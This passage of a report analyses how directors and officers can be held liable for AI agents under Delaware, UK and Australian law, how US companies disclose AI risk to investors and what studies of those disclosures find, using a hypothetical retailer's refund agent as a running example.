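Suppose the retailer's directors hear several times that the refund agent is refusing claims it should pay, and they let it run anyway. The company pays compensation and penalties, and some shareholders want the directors to cover the cost. These shareholders can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers. In the US, the law of the state of incorporation determines what directors owe the company, and Delaware's is the most influential. Delaware courts require much more than a bad or even careless decision before they make a director pay.

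### Protection for bad and careless decisions

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. Unless shareholders rebut this presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, repeats the usual reason, that a court can hardly tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a business risk correctly.

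Shareholders could rebut the presumption by showing that most of the directors owned shares in the vendor, or that the board approved the agent knowing almost nothing about it. Such ignorance breaches the duty of care only if it amounts to gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. Even then, the directors will probably pay nothing, because most large companies have a charter clause that frees directors from damages for breaching the duty of care. Delaware has allowed these clauses since 1986. Davis Polk's *We secured dismissal of a putative derivative action* describes a recent suit against directors of Equinix, a data centre company, in which such a clause helped the defence.

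If the retailer's board approved the uncapped agent after a ten-minute demonstration, and the agent lost $16.7 million in five days, the directors would probably not have to pay damages themselves. Executives have less protection. Since 2022 a charter can also free certain officers from damages for carelessness, but not in derivative suits.

The clause can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders try to prove one of those. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so they also have to show why they can sue without asking it. According to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court's Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit*, they can do so only if at least half of the directors gained personally from the alleged misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who did or does. The complaint has to support this with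 specific facts before shareholders can question any witnesses. They therefore rely heavily on minutes and board papers, which they can inspect under Delaware law, and many of these suits are decided on those documents alone.

### The duty of oversight

Much of the harm an agent does will come from something the board never voted on. Directors' duty to oversee such risks is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Delaware decision. They can breach it by making no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings central risks to the board's attention, or by having such a system and consciously failing to monitor it or respond to its warnings.

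Either way, shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court classed this as a breach of loyalty, because a director who knowingly neglects the company is not being loyal to it. The charter clause doesn't apply to such a breach, so directors may have to pay damages. But proving what directors knew is harder than proving that they oversaw the company badly. If carelessness were enough, shareholders could use an oversight claim to get around both the clause and the business judgment rule, since almost any loss looks preventable afterwards. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that William Allen, the judge in the original case, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

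*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding where a risk is critical to the business. The case followed a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's ice cream that killed three people, as Weinstein, de Wied and Richter recount in *Caremark Liability for Regulatory Compliance Oversight*. Blue Bell's managers followed some of the food safety rules, but the complaint alleged that no system existed for reporting on food safety to the board, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue. Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell Ice Cream Listeria Outbreak and Its Fallout* (2019) quotes the court as saying that a board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try", and the managers' compliance didn't show that the directors had done so.

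Shareholders whose suit survives a motion to dismiss can still lose at trial. The Blue Bell case reached trial only in 2026. According to *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (Kay, 2026), a vice president testified that the company had found possible contamination in 2011 and that its chief executive at the time had stopped further testing. Even so, when the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a victory for the directors as highly probable.

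Driving software is clearly critical to a robotaxi company in this sense. A single refund agent is probably not critical to a retailer, although a set of agents that handles all its payments might be.

In January 2023 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate disputes, extended the duty of oversight to officers. It declined to dismiss a claim that the former head of human resources at McDonald's had ignored signs of sexual harassment, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Officers have to respond to warnings within their own area and pass serious ones upward, but shareholders must prove bad faith, as they must with directors. Five weeks later the court dismissed the claim against the company's directors, who had responded to the problem. At the retailer, a head of customer service who hid bad audit results could therefore face a claim even if the directors, who never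 saw the results, did not.

### Boeing in 2021 and 2026

Boeing's directors faced two oversight claims, and the same judge, Morgan Zurn, decided both motions to dismiss.

| | September 2021 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What had happened | Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people | A door plug blew out in flight, causing eight minor injuries |
| Committee for aircraft safety | None, according to the complaint | An independent committee that met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
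| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion, according to the complaint | Discussed at every meeting |
| Outcome | The claim survived, and the parties settled for $237.5 million | The court dismissed the claim |

The 2021 settlement also required reforms, including the safety committee, regular safety reports to the board and at least three directors with relevant expertise. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening came off an Alaska Airlines plane at 15,000 feet. Workers repairing nearby rivets had removed four bolts and not put them back, and nobody had recorded the removal or inspected the work.

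Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) explained before the ruling that shareholders wanted stiffer liability for a company that fails again after promising reforms. The reforms instead helped the directors. The complaint described, over 95 pages, reports to the board about inexperienced workers, defective parts and poor recordkeeping, and Zurn treated most of this as evidence that the reporting worked.

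A red flag had to alert directors to the company's lawbreaking or to impending serious harm so clearly that ignoring it implied conscious neglect. It also had to concern misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Zurn found that many of the reports described ordinary business risks and that others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. Employees had wrongly certified some manufacturing steps as complete, but managers were already working on the problem.

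Other recent rulings have favoured shareholders more. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden contrast the Boeing decision with a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank, in which the court let a claim proceed because directors had apparently delayed ending illegal overdraft fees for a year and a half while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue. The court also accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support...* (2026) describes another recent case in which a claim over ignored warnings survived. It is probably too early to say that the law has become narrower, since Boeing's directors had done much more than Regions' directors seem to have done.

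### Better oversight or better records

Drawing on the Boeing ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to keep a record, made at the time, that shows they engaged with the risks reported to them. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, give two examples of minutes about AI. They think the first offers no protection, as it records only that the technology chief gave an update and the board took no action. They consider the second enough to satisfy both parts of the duty, as it records that directors asked about a backlog in testing a model, wanted written answers within 30 days and scheduled a follow-up.

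A good secretary could produce the second kind of minutes for a board that never reads the answers. Some facts in the Boeing case support this concern. The rate of wrongly certified steps stayed about the same from 2021 to 2023, and managers told the audit committee that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. The court still considered the effort sufficient.

Zurn's treatment of the regulator's letters is more troubling. Directors knew that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of corrective action, but the complaint didn't show that they knew what the letters were about, so Zurn did not count them as red flags. A director who had asked for the details would have been easier to sue. A board that deliberately avoided asking could appear to have acted in bad faith, but shareholders would struggle to prove that it did so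 on purpose.

Still, the ruling rewards actions that would be hard to fake with better minutes. Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the blowout, and some of its members planned to join a factory inspection, which took place less than two weeks later. Before the accident, managers had repeatedly delayed increases in production, and the board had approved a $100 million investment in a struggling supplier. The opposite ruling would also have done harm, because if shareholders could use every report of a problem as evidence of disloyalty, lawyers would advise boards to ask for fewer reports.

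The ruling therefore encourages oversight but gives directors little legal reason to find out whether their oversight works. The retailer's audit committee can find out with little effort by recording what changed after each warning. Its minutes might show that the agent's error rate doubled in March, that the committee lowered the limit on each refund from $2,000 to $200, and that the rate was back to normal in May. Such a record would protect the directors in court and let them see whether the lower limit had helped.

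### Three decisions about an agent

**The agent loses money.** A gang discovers wording that makes the refund agent pay, and the retailer loses millions. Shareholders who sued the board for not insisting on a cap would almost certainly lose, because how much to spend on preventing fraud by outsiders is a business judgment. Zurn cites a 2022 Delaware opinion that found no case imposing oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Court of Chancery also rejected an oversight claim based on failed investments. Repeated warnings about losses would not necessarily make the directors liable, because directors who keep the agent in the expectation that it will improve may be mistaken without being disloyal.

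In a hypothetical case, a bad update makes a retailer's AI agent refuse refunds that consumer law requires, and it turns away more than 8,000 customers in five days before anyone notices. The retailer may owe compensation and penalties, but the directors received no warning, so they can't have consciously ignored one. Shareholders would have to argue that the board had made no effort to set up reporting on a central legal risk. That argument is plausible if agents make most of the company's legally regulated decisions and the board has never discussed them. If the audit committee had received monthly samples of the agent's decisions, the claim would probably fail, even if the samples were too small to catch the fault.

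**The agent keeps running after repeated warnings.** For six months, auditors report that the agent is refusing refunds the law requires, and the company's top lawyer tells the board that the refusals are illegal. Replacing the agent would cost the retailer $150,000 a month in savings, so the directors decide to keep it until after Christmas. This resembles the Regions case, in which the bank paid $191 million in refunds and penalties. *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the suit seeks the whole sum from the directors personally.

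Even the third decision would not always lead to liability. If the directors had told managers to fix the fault at once, and two attempts had failed, they would look more like Boeing's board. If the reports had mentioned only a "moderate risk" in refund accuracy, they might not count as red flags. The directors come closest to liability when they know the agent is breaking the law and choose to keep the savings.

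The threat of a Caremark claim therefore has little influence on the original approval. Directors can skip the pilot, accept the vendor's claims and set no cap with little risk of paying damages. They have more reason to care about what happens after launch, particularly whether someone reports illegal conduct to them and whether they act on it.

### Lawsuits that involve AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 14, 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). As of June, Coleman and colleagues also knew of no final decision, and none appears to have followed by early December. They expect the courts to apply the existing principles unchanged. That seems likely, but an AI agent may make the facts harder to establish. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that companies often can't explain why a model behaved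 as it did, which makes it hard to monitor the model or diagnose a failure.

In an earlier, related case, a T-Mobile shareholder claimed that the company's directors had pooled customer data to help its German parent's AI projects, making the data easier to steal. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile's Win in Data Aggregation Lawsuit Affirmed in Delaware* (2025) reports that the state's Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal. The case offers little guidance on how directors should oversee an AI system because the dispute was about the parent's influence and the risk of hacking.

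The derivative suit over DoubleVerify, which checks whether people actually see online advertisements, is also an imperfect test. A shareholder filed it in a federal court in New York on December 9, 2025, against some of the company's directors and officers. According to The D&O Diary's *Digital Ad Analytic Firm Hit with AI Related Disclosure Suit* (2025), the complaint alleges that the company billed customers for advertisements shown to bots. It also alleges that the company didn't tell investors how much business it was losing as advertisers moved to closed platforms such as Meta's, where DoubleVerify's AI-powered service was costly to adapt and competitors were better placed.

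The complaint alleges breach of fiduciary duty, but it is mainly about disclosure and repeats much of an earlier securities suit. Most of the alleged harm comes from AI that other people deployed, so a ruling would be more useful to a board worried about rivals' AI than to one deciding whether to stop its own agent. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the suit can proceed.

The claims about bots resemble those in a March 2025 report by the research firm Adalytics, which DoubleVerify is suing for defamation. A judge has let part of that case continue, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. If DoubleVerify shows that the report was wrong, the derivative suit will lose some of its support, though the claims about closed platforms could still stand.

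### When AI does the monitoring

A board can also use AI for oversight. Companies already use it to screen transactions, look for security breaches and filter internal complaints, so it affects which problems directors hear about. Summarising a paper on this in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, March 2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that the legal standard stays the same but the evidence of good faith changes. Directors don't need to understand how a model works, but they need to make a real effort to learn what job it does, have someone test it, and check from time to time whether they should still rely on it.

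Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, or on experts chosen with reasonable care. Matera warns that this protection doesn't cover blind reliance. Software is neither an officer nor an expert in the usual sense, so a board would probably do better to name the person who vouches for the system than to say it trusted the system.

His most useful idea is that a warning can be about the monitoring itself. Suppose the retailer's AI filter passes 40 serious complaints a month to the audit committee. After an update it passes five, while complaints to the consumer regulator double. The mismatch suggests that the filter has stopped working, though the committee may take the drop as good news. If directors know about the mismatch and do nothing, a court might infer that they consciously disregarded the problem.

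The August Boeing ruling, which came after Matera's article, makes that inference harder to establish. Judges could well treat a falling number of alerts as a general risk rather than a clear sign of illegality. A weak filter might even protect directors from liability, because they can't ignore a warning they never receive. Matera accepts this result because the alternative would be punishing directors for mere negligence.

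The retailer can deal with the practical problem more easily than the legal one. Each quarter, an employee could read 300 randomly chosen complaints that the filter discarded. If none is serious, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the discarded complaints were serious. The committee would then have independent evidence about the filter's performance.

### The duty of care in the UK and Australia

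British and Australian law makes carelessness riskier for directors. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court judges a director against what someone in that role should know, and expects more of a director who has special knowledge. An AI specialist on the board might therefore have to notice a flaw in the refund agent's pilot that colleagues could miss. A company can't excuse its directors in advance from liability to it for negligence, as a Delaware company can, although it may buy insurance for them. Shareholders still need a court's permission to continue a derivative claim, and few try. (The SMCR, which applies to named executives at financial firms, is separate.)

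Australia's Corporations Act imposes a similar duty of care and includes a business judgment rule, which protects directors only if they informed themselves to an extent they reasonably believed appropriate. The larger difference is that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission can take directors to court itself and ask for penalties, without waiting for shareholders to sue. In 2011 it won a case against directors of the Centro property group, who had approved accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and auditors had also missed the error, but the court held that directors had to read the accounts and apply their own knowledge to them. The court declared that the non-executive directors had broken the law but imposed no further penalty on them.

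By analogy, an Australian director who approved the refund agent without reading a pilot report that clearly showed unlawful refusals could be liable for carelessness alone. A director of a Delaware company who did the same would probably not be liable unless shareholders could prove bad faith. In principle, this difference gives boards in Australia and the UK a stronger reason to examine an agent before they approve it, but there is no good evidence yet that they examine agents more carefully.

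## What companies tell investors about AI risk

Shareholders can hold directors to their duties only if they learn what the company's AI agents are doing. At a listed US company, much of what they know comes from its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates what companies tell investors. If companies disclosed there how they control their agents, investors could respond by selling their shares or voting against directors, which might lead boards to decide more carefully.

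### What US law requires

No SEC disclosure rule is specific to AI, but a listed company has to describe its material risks, including any from AI, in its annual report. In June 2024 SEC staff said they consider whether a company describes the risks specific to it, whether it covers its current and planned uses of AI, and whether it has a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The statement created no new obligations.

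Whether a loss is material depends partly on the size of the company. Suppose the hypothetical retailer's refund agent wrongly refuses 8,333 claims averaging $100, so customers lose about $833,000. If the retailer earns $200 million a year, that is 0.4% of its profit, far below the 5% that accountants often use as a first guide. Illegal conduct can make even a small sum material, so the retailer's lawyers would have to consider whether the refusals broke the law, but they might reasonably leave the episode out of the annual report. A company that earns $2 million a year could hardly leave it out, because the same sum would be about 42% of its profit.

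The law also treats silence differently from a misleading statement, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues explain in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, investors can't use the main antifraud rule to sue over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But a company may mislead investors if it presents a risk as hypothetical after the harm has occurred. The SEC settled such charges with Facebook, the publisher Pearson and Altaba, formerly Yahoo. If the retailer warned that its agent "could" refuse valid claims when it had already refused thousands, investors might find it easier to sue than if the retailer had never mentioned the agent.

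### The advisory committee's proposal

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on AI. Fourteen members voted for it, two voted against and two abstained, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out what companies would have to do:

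- Define what they mean by "artificial intelligence".
- Disclose how the board oversees AI deployment, if it does.
- Report the material effects of deployment on internal operations and, separately, on customers and products.

The committee considered current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent". It cited figures showing that 40% of S&P 500 companies provide AI-related disclosures and 15% disclose board oversight of AI. According to the same source, 60% consider AI a material risk, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% unless the 40% counts only a narrower kind of disclosure.

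SEC chairman Paul Atkins opposed new AI disclosure requirements in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (Atkins, 2025). He argued that existing rules already require companies to report anything material about AI, and that the SEC shouldn't write detailed requirements for every "new thing". His position is reasonable if companies apply those rules well, but he offered no evidence that they do.

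In *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, fellow commissioner Peirce (2025) asked why companies that use AI differently should describe it alike. She pointed out that only the third part of the recommendation was limited to material information, so a company that barely uses AI would still have to define AI and describe its board's oversight. She also objected that having to disclose oversight could push companies to set up "a superfluous AI oversight function".

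Committees and risk officers that banks appointed under legal pressure had no clear effect on risk, which gives that worry some support. But the proposal doesn't require a new committee. The retailer could comply by stating that its audit committee reviews a monthly sample of the refund agent's decisions. A more serious weakness is that a company could also write that its audit committee "oversees AI" even if the committee had never discussed an agent. Investors would learn little unless companies had to describe what the committee does.

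Another commissioner, Uyeda, gave a more mixed response in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). He liked the committee's decision to build on existing rules but doubted that boards could reliably tell AI from older automation. He also argued that investors who dislike how a company is governed can choose not to invest. This arguably supports the committee, because investors can't avoid companies with weak oversight of AI unless they can identify them.

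The D&O Diary faulted the proposal for not expressly covering the risks of deployment or the effects of AI used by competitors, suppliers and customers. For agents, the omission of deployment risks matters more, because a company could report that an agent had cut its costs by $150,000 a month without mentioning how much money the agent could lose.

### What the SEC has done since

The SEC has not adopted the recommendation, and most of its other plans would reduce disclosure. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (January 2026) criticised the size of the SEC's main set of disclosure rules. In February, Atkins and the head of the SEC's corporate finance division objected to "regulation by shaming", meaning disclosure rules that press companies to adopt particular governance practices. They also considered risk sections too long and defensive, according to Jones Day's *SEC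 Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). Atkins repeated his objection to AI-specific mandates in his first speech devoted to AI, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*.

In May the SEC proposed letting companies report earnings twice a year instead of every quarter, according to CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026). Companies now update their risk sections in quarterly reports when something material changes. Under the proposal, a company that began using AI agents to make payments in January might not tell investors until the summer.

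In late November, President Trump said the SEC planned to make the term "super intelligence" mandatory (Bramwell, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*, 2026). The SEC does not appear to have published such a rule. Even if it did, investors would not learn from the new term what a company's agents are allowed to do.

The SEC is more active in looking for false statements. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, but he did not name any company (Prentice, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their own use of AI. Total enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, although WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell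 a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) warns that SEC leaders don't measure success by that number. For now, a company is probably at greater risk if it makes a false statement about AI than if it discloses too little.

Proxy advisers, which recommend how shareholders should vote, could put pressure on boards without a new rule. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, added a policy on AI to its US guidelines for 2025. It generally won't recommend votes against directors over AI unless poor oversight or management of AI has materially harmed shareholders. In those cases, it considers which directors were responsible and how the board responded. The policy gives directors a reason to respond well after a costly failure but does little to make them test an agent before launch. It also doesn't cover harm that falls only on customers. The policy may lose influence because Glass Lewis plans to stop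 offering one standard set of recommendations in 2027.

### What companies actually write

Three studies have measured what companies say about AI risk. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched annual reports for words related to AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, looked for specific AI risks in a wider range of documents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared filings with recorded AI incidents.

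| Study | What the researchers examined | Main finding | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 US-listed companies, for 2020–2024 | 43% mentioned AI in their risk section for 2024, up from 4% for 2020 | A keyword can appear in a sentence that reveals nothing about the company |
| Saeri and colleagues | 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, collected in early 2026 | An estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none of 24 AI risks | The estimate rests mostly on a sample of 100 companies |
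| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 incidents from 2016 to 2026, and the filings before and after each | Half belonged to a type of risk the company disclosed neither before nor after | The databases rely on news coverage, which favours large companies |

The growth in AI keywords overstates how much investors have learned. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. Filings had an average of 11 sentences on legal risks such as new regulation, eight on competition, and five on risks such as cyberattacks, bias and unreliable systems. Of all companies, 26% mentioned AI in their risk section but not in the description of their business, so many of the warnings may concern AI that others use. For example, one energy technology company warned that attackers were using AI. The researchers found much of the language generic, though they had no systematic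 way to measure this.

Saeri and colleagues set a higher bar, because a company had to acknowledge at least one of 24 specific risks. They studied all of the 100 largest companies, of which 32 acknowledged none, and a random 100 of the next 900, of which about 65 acknowledged none. Each company in the second group stands for nine, so the estimate is

(32 + 9 × 65) / 1,000 ≈ 62%

with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. A language model did the first coding, and people checked every result. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, whose voice bot led to the cancelled job cuts, paid for the work and reviewed the design. The researchers say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

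A comparison of the companies' statements with the judgements of 272 experts found no link between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power, though it is debatable whether a retailer, for example, should, since it can do little about that. The low figures for risks closer to an agent's daily work are more worrying. Only 18% of the 100 largest acknowledged that AI can perform unreliably, 15% that attackers can exploit weaknesses in AI systems, and 1% that several agents can interact in harmful ways. Of the same 100 companies, 71 described some safeguard and 68 acknowledged some risk, so at least three described safeguards without acknowledging any risk.

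### Incidents that filings did not anticipate

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies warn about the things that later go wrong, which neither of those studies shows. They sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk. For each incident, they then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next regular filing.

| | Incidents | Share |
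|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Disclosed only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never disclosed | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and successful attacks, but 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of reliable news. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the first type of harm but not the second.

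The likely reason is that people harmed by a system failure can sue, complain to a regulator or stop buying, while no specific person has a claim when public information gets worse. The researchers observed disclosures rather than costs, so they can't rule out that companies left out some social harms that were expensive. The gap also appears within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so differences between companies can't fully explain it.

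The figure of one half understates how much companies now disclose, because it covers a decade in which disclosure grew quickly. The share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the test was also lenient, which makes disclosure look more complete than it was. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up. In a check of 94 incidents that counted as covered, one of the AI models used to code the data matched only 46 to a passage about the same kind of system or use.

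Companies that only used an AI system had warned investors of the relevant risk before 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided the system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss problems specific to AI, such as a provider changing the system without notice. Part of the gap could also come from a few large providers with long risk sections. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents.

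Companies also seem to draw little on their own AI failures when they write these sections. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. The new disclosures look more like responses to general concern about AI, or to what other companies were writing, than reports of what managers had found in their own systems.

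### Why silence does not prove ignorance

A company may know about a risk and manage it well without disclosing it. It may judge the risk immaterial, especially if the company is very large, because one incident rarely matters to investors in a company that size. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. A company may also keep quiet to avoid helping competitors, or because its lawyers worry that a detailed description will later prove misleading. Researchers can miss documents too. Saeri and colleagues invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 of the 173 that received the invitation responded.

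A company's silence about AI risk is still only weak evidence that it manages the risk badly. As an invented example, suppose half of the 1,000 largest companies manage AI risk well, and that 55% of those and 70% of the others acknowledge no AI risk. About 62% would then be silent, which matches the estimate. An investor who started with a 50% chance that a company was careful should lower it to 44% if the company is silent (0.55 / 1.25) and raise it to 60% if it acknowledges a risk (0.45 / 0.75). If careful and careless companies were equally likely to stay silent, the investor would learn nothing from silence.

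An acknowledgement of AI risk in an annual report doesn't prove much, because a lawyer can copy the paragraph from a competitor's report without asking which agents the company runs. For a director, the list of the company's agents and the audit results are far better evidence than the risk section.

### AI washing

AI washing means overstating to investors or customers what a company's AI does or how much the company uses it. If a company deceives investors this way, the SEC can act and shareholders can sue. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, as it did against Workado.

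The SEC's first cases over false or misleading claims about AI use, in March 2024, were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay $400,000 in total. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had claimed its voice-ordering system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for staff to take orders, when most orders needed human help. Presto paid no fine. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million from investors. They alleged that he had told investors AI completed the app's purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand.

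The Presto and Nate cases depend on the share of tasks the system completes without a person. Directors should see that figure before the company describes an agent as autonomous in a filing. The retailer's directors could use the same log that showed whether the vendor's agent worked alone to decide whether the chief executive could tell investors that it does.

Shareholders have sued over a wider range of statements. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let shareholders proceed with part of a suit against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers, over the company's claims about how well its model responded to a changing economy. The D&O Diary describes a suit alleging that Reddit played down the damage from Google's use of AI. Like the DoubleVerify suit, it concerns harm from AI that someone else deployed.

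Competition gives honest companies a reason to exaggerate too. If two rivals say that agents handle most of their customer service, a retailer that accurately reports a small pilot may look slow, and its share price may fall. Investors can compare these claims with harder evidence, such as how many AI specialists a company hires. That works best for companies that build their own systems. A retailer that buys its agent from a vendor may need few specialists, so a lack of hiring wouldn't show that its claims were false.

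Annual reports may contain less exaggeration than press releases and interviews. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that for 2024, 43% of companies mentioned AI among their risks, but only about 25% mentioned it when describing their business. They suggest that the SEC's warnings about AI washing may partly explain the difference. A warning about AI also carries little risk for a company and may protect it in court, while a boast can be used against it.

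An exaggerated claim can also distort later decisions about the agent. Suppose the retailer's chief executive tells investors that the agent settles nearly all refunds, and auditors then recommend sending every claim above $200 to employees. If the company followed that advice, it would have to admit that the chief executive's statement was no longer true or had never been true. Companies are safest announcing how much an agent does after they have decided how much it should do, and even then the announcement should leave room to reduce the agent's role.

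### Whether disclosure improves decisions

Nobody has yet tested whether disclosing AI risks leads companies to deploy agents more carefully. Evidence from other fields is encouraging for rules that make companies report something countable. After the UK required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. The comparison accounts for changes that affected all of Europe, but other British policies at the time may explain part of the drop.

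Mine safety is a cleaner test of how disclosure to investors affects companies. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, companies that own US mines and file with the SEC have had to include the mines' safety records in their financial reports. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Christensen and others that found injuries fell after the change. Investors and executives probably started paying more attention to this information, since the records were already public elsewhere and the improvement can't have come from new facts.

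Cybersecurity disclosures became less informative as more companies made them, and the same could happen with AI. Before 2011, companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, so the disclosures gave investors useful information. That year the SEC issued guidance, and companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed. The link between disclosure and later breaches weakened, according to another study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

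AI risk sections currently resemble the cyber disclosures more than the mine records. If a rule required companies to describe their AI risks in general terms, they would probably write more paragraphs like the ones they already write. The committee's proposal that companies disclose board oversight has the same weakness, but its request for the material effects of deployment could produce useful figures.

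Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small common set of AI risks, and that companies in vulnerable sectors or particular roles, such as deployers, report on additional ones. They also want companies to state which safeguard addresses which risk. This would make filings easier to compare, and matching safeguards to risks would expose some empty statements. But a company could still meet the requirement by listing "robust controls" as its safeguard against fraud.

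A few numbers about AI agents would be harder to fake. A retailer could report how many of its agents can move money without approval, the most they could lose in total before someone stopped them, how many of their decisions auditors checked and how many of those were wrong, and how often it suspended an agent. An investor who read that auditors had found 36 errors in 12,000 decisions, and that the agents could lose at most $2.5 million, would know more than most risk sections reveal.

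Disclosing AI agents' error rates and refund limits has drawbacks. A company could lower its reported error rate by auditing easy cases or defining errors narrowly, so an outsider would have to check the method. Publishing the exact limit on each refund would help thieves, a reason to report only the total. Small companies would find the work expensive, and the numbers for many agents would not be material to investors. A voluntary standard for companies that depend heavily on agents might be a better start than a rule for every company.

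Some evidence suggests that publishing an AI system's errors can lead its provider to change it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which AI providers reduced differences in accuracy between groups of people after an independent audit made the differences public. The auditors tested the systems themselves, so the results didn't depend on companies assessing their own work. By contrast, the changes that followed incidents at Cruise, Meta and Snap came after pressure from regulators, courts or the press, and Allmendinger and colleagues don't credit securities filings with any of those changes.

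Disclosure could also help the company itself. To report the largest combined loss its agents could cause, the retailer would first have to find all of them, including the small ones that employees set up without permission.

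## Holding named executives accountable

A company that has found all its agents still has to say who is responsible for each one. Most companies can leave this vague, but UK banks, insurers and other financial firms cannot, because the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) makes named executives responsible for defined areas and lets regulators punish them personally. It took effect for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis in which few senior bankers were penalized, and was later extended to most other financial firms. The regime would not cover the hypothetical retailer unless it also sold credit or insurance, so the example here is a bank that buys a similar agent to decide 50,000 disputed payments a month.

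### How the regime works

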